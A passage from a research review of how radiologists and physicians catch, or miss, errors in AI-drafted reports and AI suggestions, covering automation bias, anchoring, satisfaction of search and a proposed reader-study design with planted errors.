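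*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), a larger reader study, let readers see the images but planted no errors. They reported chest X-rays in free text, in an empty structured template, and in the same template filled in by an AI model. The researchers warned them that the model was a work in progress and could make mistakes. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that there were eight readers and 35 bedside X-rays, and that the prefilled template improved accuracy. Four of the eight readers were novices, including medical students. The errors were the model's own, which makes them more realistic than Acosta's, but the overall gain in accuracy does not show how many of them survived.

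### Physicians editing drafted messages

The clearest evidence that doctors let planted errors through comes from outside radiology. Many health systems now use AI to draft replies to messages that patients send through online portals, for a clinician to check and send. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 experiment by researchers at MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory. They asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four drafts contained a serious error:

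- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, that treated it as a stomach bug

Each error got past at least 65% of the 20 physicians. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis. Each physician reviewed four drafts with errors, which gave the group 80 chances to catch one, and they missed at least 54 (68%). Nineteen of the 20 sent at least one erroneous reply. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

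Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each draft containing an error unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four of the 20 must have edited each draft without correcting the error. A hospital that assumes edited drafts have been checked would therefore overestimate how much checking physicians do. The same applies in radiology, where edits are easy to count and a radiologist may reword one sentence without checking the next against the images.

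The gap between the 68% miss rate and Gertz's 11% to 20% suggests that people catch far fewer errors when they edit than when they proofread, but the experiments differ in almost everything, including the profession of the readers and the difficulty of the errors. The difference in task probably matters, since Gertz's radiologists were looking for errors while the primary care physicians were trying to answer patients. Most of the physicians' drafts were also fine, and the researchers suspect that this made them less vigilant.

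The experiment also gave the physicians less choice than they have at work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts available. Errors in unused drafts do no harm, and radiologists at Northwestern can also ignore a draft by not selecting its template. The error survival rate among drafts that radiologists open should therefore be separated from the rate among all drafts.

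Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, gave nine eye surgeons in India AI-drafted answers to 144 common questions about cataract surgery. No errors were planted, and the surgeons edited only 34 of the answers. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left in advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong." Despite this leniency, which may be familiar to radiologists, other surgeons who didn't know how each answer had been produced rated the edited drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than answers written from scratch.

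Reviewers can also be very effective. *For the record*, a review of software for clinical notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. But a doctor who dictated a note already knows what it should say, while a radiologist reviewing an AI draft has to work that out from the images with the model's answer already on the screen.

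### A design that would measure survival

A better experiment would use drafts from a real model and plant errors that resemble the ones the model makes, in the same proportions. A panel would decide what the correct findings were from stronger evidence, such as a CT scan taken soon after the X-ray. Radiologists who didn't know which errors were planted would grade how much each error mattered, because *RadMatch* shows that researchers' intentions are a poor guide to severity. Readers would use their normal reporting software and would not know how many drafts were wrong.

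Each test case would have three versions: a draft with a planted error, the same draft without it, and a normal template. Each version would go to different readers, so nobody would see the same case twice. The first version gives *s*, the second gives *e* (the chance that a reader introduces an error where the draft was correct), and the third gives the error rate on the same points when readers have no draft. An audit of the model's unaltered drafts would give *q*.

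Matched readings reveal AI-caused errors that averages hide. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists diagnosed brain MRI cases from the written findings with and without an AI-written impression, giving 500 comparisons. The impression changed 128 diagnoses, 104 for the better and 24 for the worse. Accuracy rose by 16 percentage points, but that figure alone does not show the 24 diagnoses that got worse.

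The sample size depends mainly on how precisely researchers want to know *s* for each type of error. For a margin of *d* on either side, with 95% confidence, the number of planted errors that readers must encounter is roughly:

> *n* = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) / *d*²

If *s* is about 40% and a margin of ten percentage points is good enough, this comes to 92 encounters. But readers differ in how thoroughly they check, so one reader's results tend to be similar, and ten encounters by one radiologist provide less information than one encounter by each of ten. If each reader meets ten errors of a given type and the correlation within a reader is 0.1 (an assumption), the study needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many encounters, or about 175. Eighteen readers would provide 180 encounters.

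That means 30 test cases each for false findings, misplaced findings and omissions, or 90 in all. Each reader would see 30 of these cases with a planted error in the draft, 30 with a correct draft and 30 with a template. The researchers would also give each reader 240 ordinary cases with correct drafts, so that only one draft in ten contained a planted error, as might happen in practice. The whole experiment would need 5,400 reports written from drafts and 540 from templates, compared with 30 and 29 in Acosta's.

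For chest CT, at Acosta's median of 435 seconds per report, each reader would need 36 hours for the drafted reports alone. Chest X-rays would be quicker. Planting errors in half the drafts, as the proofreading studies did, would save most of that time, but readers would soon learn to distrust every draft. Studying a single type of error would be a safer way to save time, and would take 1,800 drafted reports for the same precision and the same share of drafts with errors. Smaller experiments can still answer narrower questions. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, which tested false marks on images rather than drafts, collected 360 readings, more than it needed.

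These figures are closer to a minimum than to a comfortable target. Several readers would see each planted error, so a few unusually deceptive cases could shift the result. The readers would also know they were in a study, because planting errors in real patients' reports would be unethical. They would probably check more carefully than on an ordinary shift.

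## Accepting a false or misplaced finding

In experiments, radiologists often accept false findings suggested by AI, sometimes about structures they would have called normal on their own. They do this even though a false finding should be easier to catch than an omission, since they can check it by looking where the draft places it.

### How a false statement survives a look at the image

The invented draft from the first section reported a patchy opacity in the right middle lobe that "may represent pneumonia." A radiologist who reads that sentence will look at the right middle lobe, probably sooner and for longer than otherwise. Ribs, blood vessels and soft tissue overlap on a chest X-ray, so a person who looks for a faint shadow can find one almost anywhere. Without the draft, the radiologist might have passed over such a shadow as normal, but now has to decide what it is after reading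 a draft that suggests pneumonia. The words "may represent" make that suggestion harder to reject, since a single frontal image can rarely prove that a faint shadow is not pneumonia.

A radiologist can leave a finding in an AI-drafted report without doing anything, but has to act to delete it and may want a reason to do so. If the draft mentions pneumonia and the patient turns out to have it, deleting the finding will look worse than missing pneumonia that the draft never mentioned.

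*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* shows parts of this sequence. Nine radiologists read 20 MR scans of the brain's arteries, once with AI marks on suspected aneurysms and once without. Half the scans had at least one false mark, usually on a loop in an artery or on a harmless widening where a small artery branches off.

Without AI, the three least experienced readers, all residents, were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of the falsely marked segments. With AI, they were certain in only seven. Across all nine readers, most increases in suspicion were for segments that the reader had confidently called normal without AI. The false marks may have made readers study a loop that they would otherwise have passed over. The residents also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with AI and nine times without it, so some patients would have had an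 extra scan because of a false mark.

Two of the radiologists said that fear of legal consequences would make them follow up a finding the AI had marked, even if they doubted it. Another said that positive AI results unsettle referring doctors, so a radiologist who disagrees with the AI has to justify disagreeing. This pressure could be weaker with drafts, because clinicians don't normally see a sentence that the radiologist deleted before signing. But a hospital that stores its drafts, as Northwestern does, has a record of the deletion.

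### Wrong ratings and false marks

The largest effect comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors choose the next step in care. Each mammogram came with a suggested category from a simulated AI system that the radiologists believed was real. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

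The table combines the results with the readers' average mammography experience, as reported in Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Readers | Number | Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
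| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers failed to correct about 80%, 75% and 55% of the wrong suggestions, respectively (the survival rate *s* in the earlier section). Suggestions that were too high are the nearest equivalent of a false finding, and they swayed the inexperienced readers most. Those readers scored 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

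Dratsch and colleagues did not have the radiologists read the same mammograms without AI suggestions, so the harm from wrong suggestions is hard to measure. If the inexperienced readers would have rated 60% correctly on their own (an invented figure), right suggestions would have raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. A third of the 60-point gap between their accuracy with right and wrong suggestions would then be a benefit of AI. Across all 40 mammograms, the inexperienced readers rated about 62% correctly and the very experienced about 71%, but it is unknown whether either group would have done better alone.

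A wrong rating also doesn't prove that the reader followed the AI, because the reader could have chosen a wrong category other than the one the AI suggested. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with residents in breast imaging, counted a response as automation bias only if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This measure is stricter, but it still includes residents who would have given the same wrong answer without the AI.

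AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment that did include unaided readings. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone and then, at least a month later, read them with AI categories. The researchers had shifted 30% of these categories by one step. These radiologists followed wrong categories too, but two readers at each level of experience are too few to show much about who is most at risk.

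Most false findings in drafts probably survive review less often than the errors in Dratsch's study. A BI-RADS category is a summary judgment that a reader can't refute by looking at one spot, while an invented pleural effusion is much easier to rule out. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also warns against applying Dratsch's figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

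Real AI tools had a smaller effect on ordinary chest X-rays. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich tested four commercial tools on X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read the cases without AI and with each tool. No tool consistently improved accuracy. For pleural effusions and lung nodules, accuracy fell in several pairings of radiologist and tool because the radiologist reported more false positives. Four of the five radiologists nevertheless felt more confident with AI.

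Some of those false positives may have been real findings. The researchers judged the readings against the original clinical reports, with CT findings where available. If the original radiologist had missed a small effusion and the patient had no CT, a reader who correctly accepted the AI's mark would have been marked wrong.

### Anchoring, trust and effort

At least three causes could explain why Dratsch's readers followed wrong suggestions. They may have started from the category on the screen and adjusted it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have taught them to trust the system. Or agreeing may have taken less work than establishing that a category was wrong.

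Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tried to measure anchoring. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 microscope images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI estimate on the screen. The weight that an expert gives the AI is the share of the distance from the expert's own estimate to the AI's that the final estimate covers:

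> weight = (final − own) / (AI − own)

An expert who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% gave the AI a weight of 0.5. In a related statistical model of all the estimates, the experts' first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimates had a weight of 0.44.

A weight near one half isn't necessarily a bias, since averaging two equally good, independent estimates is sensible. The model probably also overestimates the AI's influence. An expert who ignored the AI and looked at the image again would often move closer to the AI's estimate, because both estimates tend toward the true percentage.

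The reversals are better evidence of harm. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert whose estimate had been on the correct side of a 25% cutoff followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29, the AI moved an expert's estimate from the wrong side to the correct one. On average, the experts' estimates still came closer to the true percentage with AI. The 560 estimates include those for which the AI was right, so the 7% does not measure how often AI errors survive review.

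Evidence for learned trust is indirect. Dratsch's inexperienced readers rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own ability at two, according to Diagnostic Imaging. In another experiment, five radiologists reviewed AI drafts for 756 chest X-rays, and the share they approved without revision rose considerably over time. The researchers attributed this to growing confidence, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The radiologists may also have stopped changing wording just because it wasn't their own.

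Experience with a tool can also teach radiologists to distrust it. The aneurysm study estimates that 2% of people have an aneurysm and cites a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5% for AI detection. At those rates, a radiologist would see about nine false alarms for every true one and might soon learn to dismiss them. The study's readers, however, saw five correct marks before they began, and half of the test scans contained only correct marks. In AI-drafted reports, most sentences are correct, but many typically describe something normal. A long run of correct sentences such as "heart size is normal" is little evidence about whether the next "possible pneumonia" is correct.

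Automation bias also increases with the complexity of verifying the automated output, according to research cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026). A radiologist may also see little point in disproving a minor finding. In *RadMatch*, radiologists graded 83% of the invented findings as clinically insignificant in reports with one or two planted errors, and 65% in reports with five to seven. A radiologist could therefore see no reason to dispute the false finding in a draft that has only one, which is probably the more common case in practice.

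An experiment could separate the three causes by giving every reader the same false pneumonia and changing one condition at a time:

- Tell half the readers that a random draw chose the sentence. They would have no reason to trust it, so any remaining influence would point to anchoring.
- Show half the readers ten flawless drafts first, and the others ten drafts with obvious errors. If trust matters, the first group should keep the false pneumonia more often.
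- Give everyone access to a recent CT scan that rules out pneumonia. It opens automatically for half the readers and takes a minute to retrieve for the others. If effort matters, the second group should keep the pneumonia more often.

The existing experiments don't separate these conditions. Rosbach and colleagues, for example, gave the experts a ten-second countdown for half the images, and the weight the experts gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. They may have had too little time either to check that estimate or to form their own.

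### Readers who resist false findings

Some radiologists discount false positives well. In the aneurysm study, the three very experienced neuroradiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of the falsely marked segments, both with AI and without it. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of chest X-rays in clinical use, AI alone marked 1.7 times as many positive findings as radiologists reported with its help, so they must have rejected at least 41% of its marks. The rejections weren't necessarily correct, though the radiologists could also use the side view of the chest, which most such tools ignore.

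Radiologists may correct AI more readily than they correct a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined mammograms that a second reader checked after a first opinion from either AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI. (Doubling the odds would raise a 50% chance to 67%.) Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% vs. 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

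The AI's mistakes may have been easier to see. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues tested the effect of the label separately. They gave clinicians the same advice, labeled as coming from either AI or a human expert, and wrong advice reduced accuracy regardless of the label. Telling radiologists that a draft came from AI therefore probably won't be enough to make them catch its false findings.

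The effect of AI varies greatly between radiologists. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analyzed readings by 140 radiologists, who estimated the probability of 15 chest X-ray abnormalities on a scale from 0 to 100, with and without seeing the AI's estimates. Averaged over all the abnormalities, the effect of AI ranged from increasing a radiologist's error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4. For whether the X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from an increase of 8.9 points to a reduction of 5.6.

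Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who benefited. Skill without AI did not predict it either when the researchers measured skill and benefit on different cases. Using the same cases for both made weak readers falsely appear to benefit most, because a radiologist who does badly on a case by chance will probably do better the second time, with or without help.

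This may not contradict Dratsch's finding that experience protects readers, because Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of good and bad advice. Inexperienced readers may follow more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, and the gains and losses would partly cancel in a net measure. In the aneurysm study, the residents' sensitivity rose from 0.69 to 1.00 with AI, while their specificity fell from 0.81 to 0.66, though the fall could be due to chance (*p* = 0.20). The very experienced readers hardly changed on either measure. Computer assistance can also harm strong readers more. Roy and colleagues cite Povyakalo and colleagues' analysis of older mammography software, in which the software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 14.5 for the six most discriminating.

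In Yu's data, false positives also seem to do more harm than false reassurance of the same size. The radiologists' error grew by 2.9 points when the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too high, but shrank by 2.7 points when it was 20 to 40 points too low. The radiologists may have tended to overestimate the probability in the latter cases, and the AI's low number may have brought their estimates down. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mental mechanism from this pattern, because the AI's error, the true probability and the radiologist's own estimate are hard to separate.

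### From ratings and marks to sentences

There is much less evidence on full drafts. A draft presents a false finding in fluent prose, which may sound more certain than the model's output deserves. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this a plausible concern but says none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

*Fool Me Once* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing how radiologists handle false findings in AI-drafted reports. Its participants were 85 doctors and medical students with training in chest X-rays, most of whom were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one abnormality, and 30% of its suggestions were wrong. Each suggestion came with a short written justification, a heat map, both or neither. The justifications were written by a model trained on real radiology reports.

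When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants were six to seven percentage points less accurate with text alone than with a heat map, with or without text. Texts were most misleading when they supported a wrong suggestion with comparatively accurate statements. Participants were then 10% more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation. A draft could easily have the same effect, for example by correctly describing a faint opacity but wrongly calling it pneumonia.

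Participants took 43 seconds per X-ray with the text explanation and 36 with no explanation, though some of the extra time must have gone on reading. They judged the version with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the version with text, although the two were equally accurate. Text can therefore increase trust in an AI that is no more accurate. But Kayser and colleagues asked participants only whether they agreed with a single suggestion, and nobody had to edit or sign a report. Specialist radiologists might also be harder to persuade.

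Other features of a draft could help a false finding survive review. Radiologists may be more likely to believe the finding if the sentences around it are correct, and more willing to leave it in if it is hedged. Removing it may also take more work if the impression has to be rewritten as well as the findings. None of the experiments described here isolated these effects.

Radiologists may also check drafted text more carefully. A sentence that gives a lobe, a size and a side contains several claims they can compare with the image, whereas the single word "pneumonia" contains one. Radiologists sign the text as their own, and many have practice in correcting trainees. They also have to read a sentence to edit it, while they can dismiss a mark at a glance. These possibilities are just as untested for false findings in AI drafts, because the experiment by Acosta and colleagues was too small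 to settle them.

### Findings on the wrong side

No published experiment appears to measure how often radiologists accept an AI statement that puts a real abnormality on the wrong side. Researchers have studied side errors in radiologists' own reports. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), for example, cites a 2013 paper by Luetmer and colleagues on reports produced with and without speech recognition. Studies of this kind don't show whether a radiologist would correct the side in an AI draft.

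The experiments on false findings could not test whether readers would accept a finding reported in the wrong location. A BI-RADS category doesn't specify a side. In the aneurysm study, the researchers grouped some neighboring artery segments so that a slightly wrong location would not count as an error. Some of Kayser's texts gave a location, but participants judged only whether the abnormality was present.

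How easily a radiologist catches a wrong side could depend on how they work. A radiologist who reads "small left pleural effusion" and then checks the left lung will find no fluid there, but one who has already noticed the effusion on the right may skim over the word "left." The mistake is easier to miss because a chest X-ray is usually displayed with the patient's left side on the right of the screen. Proofreaders caught side confusions fairly well, but they could compare one part of a report with another.

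A direct test would need only two groups of patients. For patients with an effusion on the right, some radiologists would receive a draft that put it on the right and others a draft that put it on the left. For patients without an effusion, the draft would report one. If wrong-side effusions survived review more often than invented ones, radiologists would probably be more likely to accept the wrong side because the effusion itself was real.

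## Missing a finding the draft leaves out

Omissions are harder to catch than false findings because nothing in the draft shows the reviewer where to look. In a mammography experiment published in July 2026, experienced readers found most of a set of cancers without AI, but fewer than half when they used AI that had missed those cancers.

### Nothing to check

To find the nodule missing from the invented draft in the first section, the reviewer has to search the lungs as if no draft existed. A sentence such as "The lungs are otherwise clear" would not make this quicker, because checking it means going over both lungs, including the parts behind the heart, ribs and collarbones. Drafts can safely save time on typing, but a reviewer who spends less time searching because of a draft will probably miss more of the omissions.

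Eye-tracking researchers usually sort missed abnormalities into three types, as Adamo, Gereke and colleagues describe in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (2021). In a search error, the reader never looks directly at the abnormality. In a recognition error, the reader looks at it too briefly to identify it. In a decision error, the reader looks long enough but dismisses it. A draft that omits a lung nodule could contribute to any of these. The radiologist might skip the upper lung, glance at the nodule and move on, or study the faint shadow and decide it is a blood vessel because the AI didn't report it. A reminder to search the whole image would help mainly with search errors.

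Researchers have proposed several reasons why a reader misses a finding that the draft leaves out. One is satisfaction of search, in which a reader who has found one abnormality misses another. A second is satisfaction of report, in which a reader repeats an error because an existing report contains it. A reader may also take the lack of any mention in the AI's draft as evidence that nothing is there, which is a form of automation bias. No published experiment appears to have isolated any of the three with AI-drafted reports. Neither Acosta's experiment nor the eye-tracking study of AI-filled templates shows how many omissions survived review. The evidence comes from studies using simulated nodules, old reports and marks on mammograms.

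### Satisfaction of search

Radiologists described this effect in the 1960s, but *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1990) was the first laboratory test of it. The researchers added simulated nodules to images that already contained a real abnormality. Readers detected the real abnormality less accurately when a nodule was present, even though the abnormality was identical in both versions and the nodule didn't overlap it.

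Early experiments didn't support the original explanation, which was that readers stop searching once they have found something. In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (1991), ten readers detected fewer of the real abnormalities when a nodule was present, but spent about as long on each X-ray. *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998) recorded the gaze of 20 radiologists, who looked at the real abnormalities for just as long with a nodule in the image as without one.

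Later evidence gives more support to the early-stopping explanation. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest CT experiment in which readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest. Total time hardly changed, so a study that measured only the total would have missed the shift.

Hollingworth and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which people looked for semi-transparent faces hidden in photographs of forests. Eighteen radiologists found 68.5% of the faint faces that appeared alone, but only 50.0% of those that appeared with an easier one. When they missed a faint face, they stopped searching after 21 seconds if they had found an easy one, and after 32 seconds if the faint face was alone. Among 60 people with no medical training, those who searched longer after finding one face found more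 second faces. The images were not X-rays, but the participants worked against a deadline, as radiologists with a long worklist effectively do.

A draft gives the radiologist the first finding without any search. The closest test of how this affects the detection of other findings is *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues, 2007). In that study, 16 readers interpreted 57 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule, and simulated computer prompts marked every nodule and nothing else. The readers reported more of the nodules than readers in an earlier experiment without prompts, but they still did worse on the other abnormalities when a nodule was present. Their accuracy on those abnormalities fell from 0.68 without the nodule to 0.65 with it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

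That loss was small and about the same size as in the earlier experiments, so perfect prompts neither eliminated satisfaction of search nor clearly made it worse. Readers also seemed more reluctant to report other abnormalities with prompts than without them, which Berbaum and colleagues took as a possible sign that the readers had searched less.

A draft could help the radiologist notice other findings. In some laboratory tasks reviewed by Adamo and colleagues, people missed fewer second targets if the first one disappeared after they found it, perhaps because they no longer had to keep it in mind. A draft that has already recorded the effusion might free some of the radiologist's attention in the same way. But people who have found one target also tend to find similar ones more easily than different ones, so a draft that mentions fluid and pneumonia could prepare a radiologist to see more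 hazy shadows but not a broken rib.

The effect may also have changed since the days of film. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 20 radiologists and 64 digital X-rays. Adding a nodule no longer made the radiologists less accurate at telling abnormal from normal, and they spent as long on each image, but they became less willing to report the other abnormality. A radiologist reviewing a draft could therefore notice the omitted nodule and still leave it out, because a faint shadow may not seem worth adding when the draft already reports two problems.

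According to AuntMinnie's *A checklist*, the Iowa researchers also tried a checklist, and it didn't reduce these misses. Many report templates work like a checklist, with a line for each organ. The checklist result gives little reason to expect that a draft with a sentence about every part of the chest will prompt a thorough search, even if it looks complete.

### Satisfaction of report

Radiopaedia's *Errors in diagnostic radiology* defines satisfaction of report as over-reliance on the prior report. After reading in last year's report that the lungs were clear, a radiologist may be less inclined to look on this year's X-ray for a nodule that was already there.

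The best-known figures come from *Fool me twice* (Kim and Mansfield, 2014), a review of delayed diagnoses. An earlier presentation of the work, reported in AuntMinnie's *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams*, included 656 examinations on which radiologists missed a diagnosis that someone made later. In 196 cases (30%), radiologists missed the diagnosis again on a later examination before anyone recognized it. X-rays accounted for 60% of these repeated misses.

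The 30% doesn't measure satisfaction of report, because a nodule that one radiologist overlooks is often hard to see, and another could easily miss it without reading the old report. Kim and Mansfield blamed several causes, including satisfaction of search, faulty reasoning and the location of the abnormality. Researchers would have to give the old report to some radiologists and withhold it from others to isolate its influence. The sample also leaves out every abnormality that nobody recognized, so the true share of repeated misses could be higher.

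An AI draft might influence a radiologist more than an old report does because the draft describes the image on the screen. A radiologist can discount last year's "lungs are clear" because a year has passed, but can't discount today's draft for that reason. Harrison.ai's software also uses previous reports as an input, so an old omission could carry over into a new draft. The radiologist would then see two reports that agree and might not realize that one had helped produce the other. Once the radiologist signs the new report, it becomes the prior report for the next examination.

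### When AI misses a cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested more directly how much readers rely on the absence of AI marks. Ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit, a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas and scores them from 0 to 100. The display showed every mark with a score of at least 10. An eye tracker recorded where the readers looked.

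The researchers chose mammograms on which the AI was often wrong. It had correctly marked 26 cancers and missed another 14. It had also put false marks on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from 10 cancers to between five and six. The survival rate, *s*, was therefore about 61%, compared with an unaided miss rate of 29% on the same cases. Long experience evidently didn't protect Taib's readers, although Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that they had little experience of using AI.

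Eye movements changed much less. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference of about one fixation over a 30-second reading. According to Hall, the researchers attributed the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses." Losing one fixation seems too small a change to explain such a large fall in sensitivity, unless that fixation would often have landed on the cancer. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it. Adamo and colleagues describe a chest X-ray study by Samuel and colleagues in which radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed.

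Individual fixations were also slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56, but accounts of the study differ on which cases this applied to. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports shorter fixations for cancers that the AI missed. Taib and colleagues' abstract and Hall both report them for mammograms with false marks. The abstract is probably right, because Hall also quotes the researchers describing a "quicker, more superficial review" of false marks.

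The readings with AI always came second, which is a weakness of the experiment because the readers may simply have become stricter by then about which women to call back for more tests. That would explain why they missed more cancers, and also why their specificity (the share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39% on the mammograms with false marks. The 26 cancers that the AI marked provide a check on this explanation, since stricter readers should have missed more of those too. Low scores on the AI's marks may also have raised specificity by reassuring the readers. On one normal mammogram, the marks had scores of 35 and 10 out of 100, and the number of readers who flagged something fell from six to two.

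The AI may also have marked something other than the cancer in some of the 14 missed cases. With a threshold as low as 10, it could have marked a harmless spot elsewhere in the same breast, and the reader might have missed the cancer because that spot distracted them rather than because the cancer was unmarked. A draft that reports a false pneumonia and leaves out a nodule would likewise create two possible reasons for missing the nodule.

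### A narrower search that improved accuracy

A year earlier, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues found in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* that radiologists using AI searched less of each mammogram but read it more accurately. Twelve breast screening radiologists from ten institutions read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both unaided and with a different commercial tool. With the tool, their accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as in Berbaum's experiments.

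| Measure | Without AI | With AI | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |

The radiologists shifted some of their attention from the rest of the breast to the suspicious area and took about as long overall. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggests that a low AI score reassured them and helped them read clearly normal cases faster. Taib's readers may have been reassured in the same way about cases where cancer was present.

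The results are compatible, because Taib's team deliberately included many AI errors. In their test set, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35%. Suppose that readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the cancers that the AI misses, as in Taib's experiment, and that the AI misses a share *m* of all cancers. To break even, their sensitivity on the cancers that it marks has to rise by:

> break-even gain = 32 × *m* / (1 − *m*)

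If the AI misses 10% of cancers, readers need to gain 3.6 points on the others to offset the 32-point loss on the ones it misses. If it misses 35%, they need to gain 17 points. But the loss might not stay at 32 points. Readers who rarely see the AI miss a cancer could come to rely on it more, which would make the loss larger when it does miss one.

In an editorial on the Gommers study, the Harvard psychologist Jeremy Wolfe noted that the AI alone had outperformed the radiologists who used it. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes his conclusion that the radiologists "could have had more faith in this AI." That may be correct for those mammograms, but it is risky advice for drafts. Mammogram readers look for signs of one disease, whereas a chest X-ray draft can leave out many kinds of abnormality.

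Taib and colleagues advise companies to set their tools to miss as little as possible, because readers can dismiss false marks. They also warn against adding marks, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more. A drafting tool set the same way would mention more doubtful findings. That would probably reduce omissions, but it would also give radiologists more false findings to delete, and they don't always delete them.

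Omissions also make it hard for radiologists to learn how far to trust a tool. A radiologist who deletes a false pneumonia finding has seen the model make a mistake, but one who misses a nodule the draft left out has no sign of an error and may trust the next draft more. In another editorial, on the Taib study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI system might not notice when a software update changes its performance.

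### Faster reading when AI finds nothing

In two studies of chest X-rays, radiologists saved the most time on images that the AI labeled normal. If the AI missed a finding on one of those images, the radiologist would have no warning of it.

Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, timed 11 radiologists at a South Korean hospital as they read 18,680 chest X-rays in routine work. The hospital's system hid the AI results in September and November 2021 and displayed them in October and December. When the AI found nothing, radiologists took an average of 13.1 seconds per X-ray with the results hidden and 10.8 seconds with them displayed. When it found an abnormality, they took 18.4 and 18.6 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

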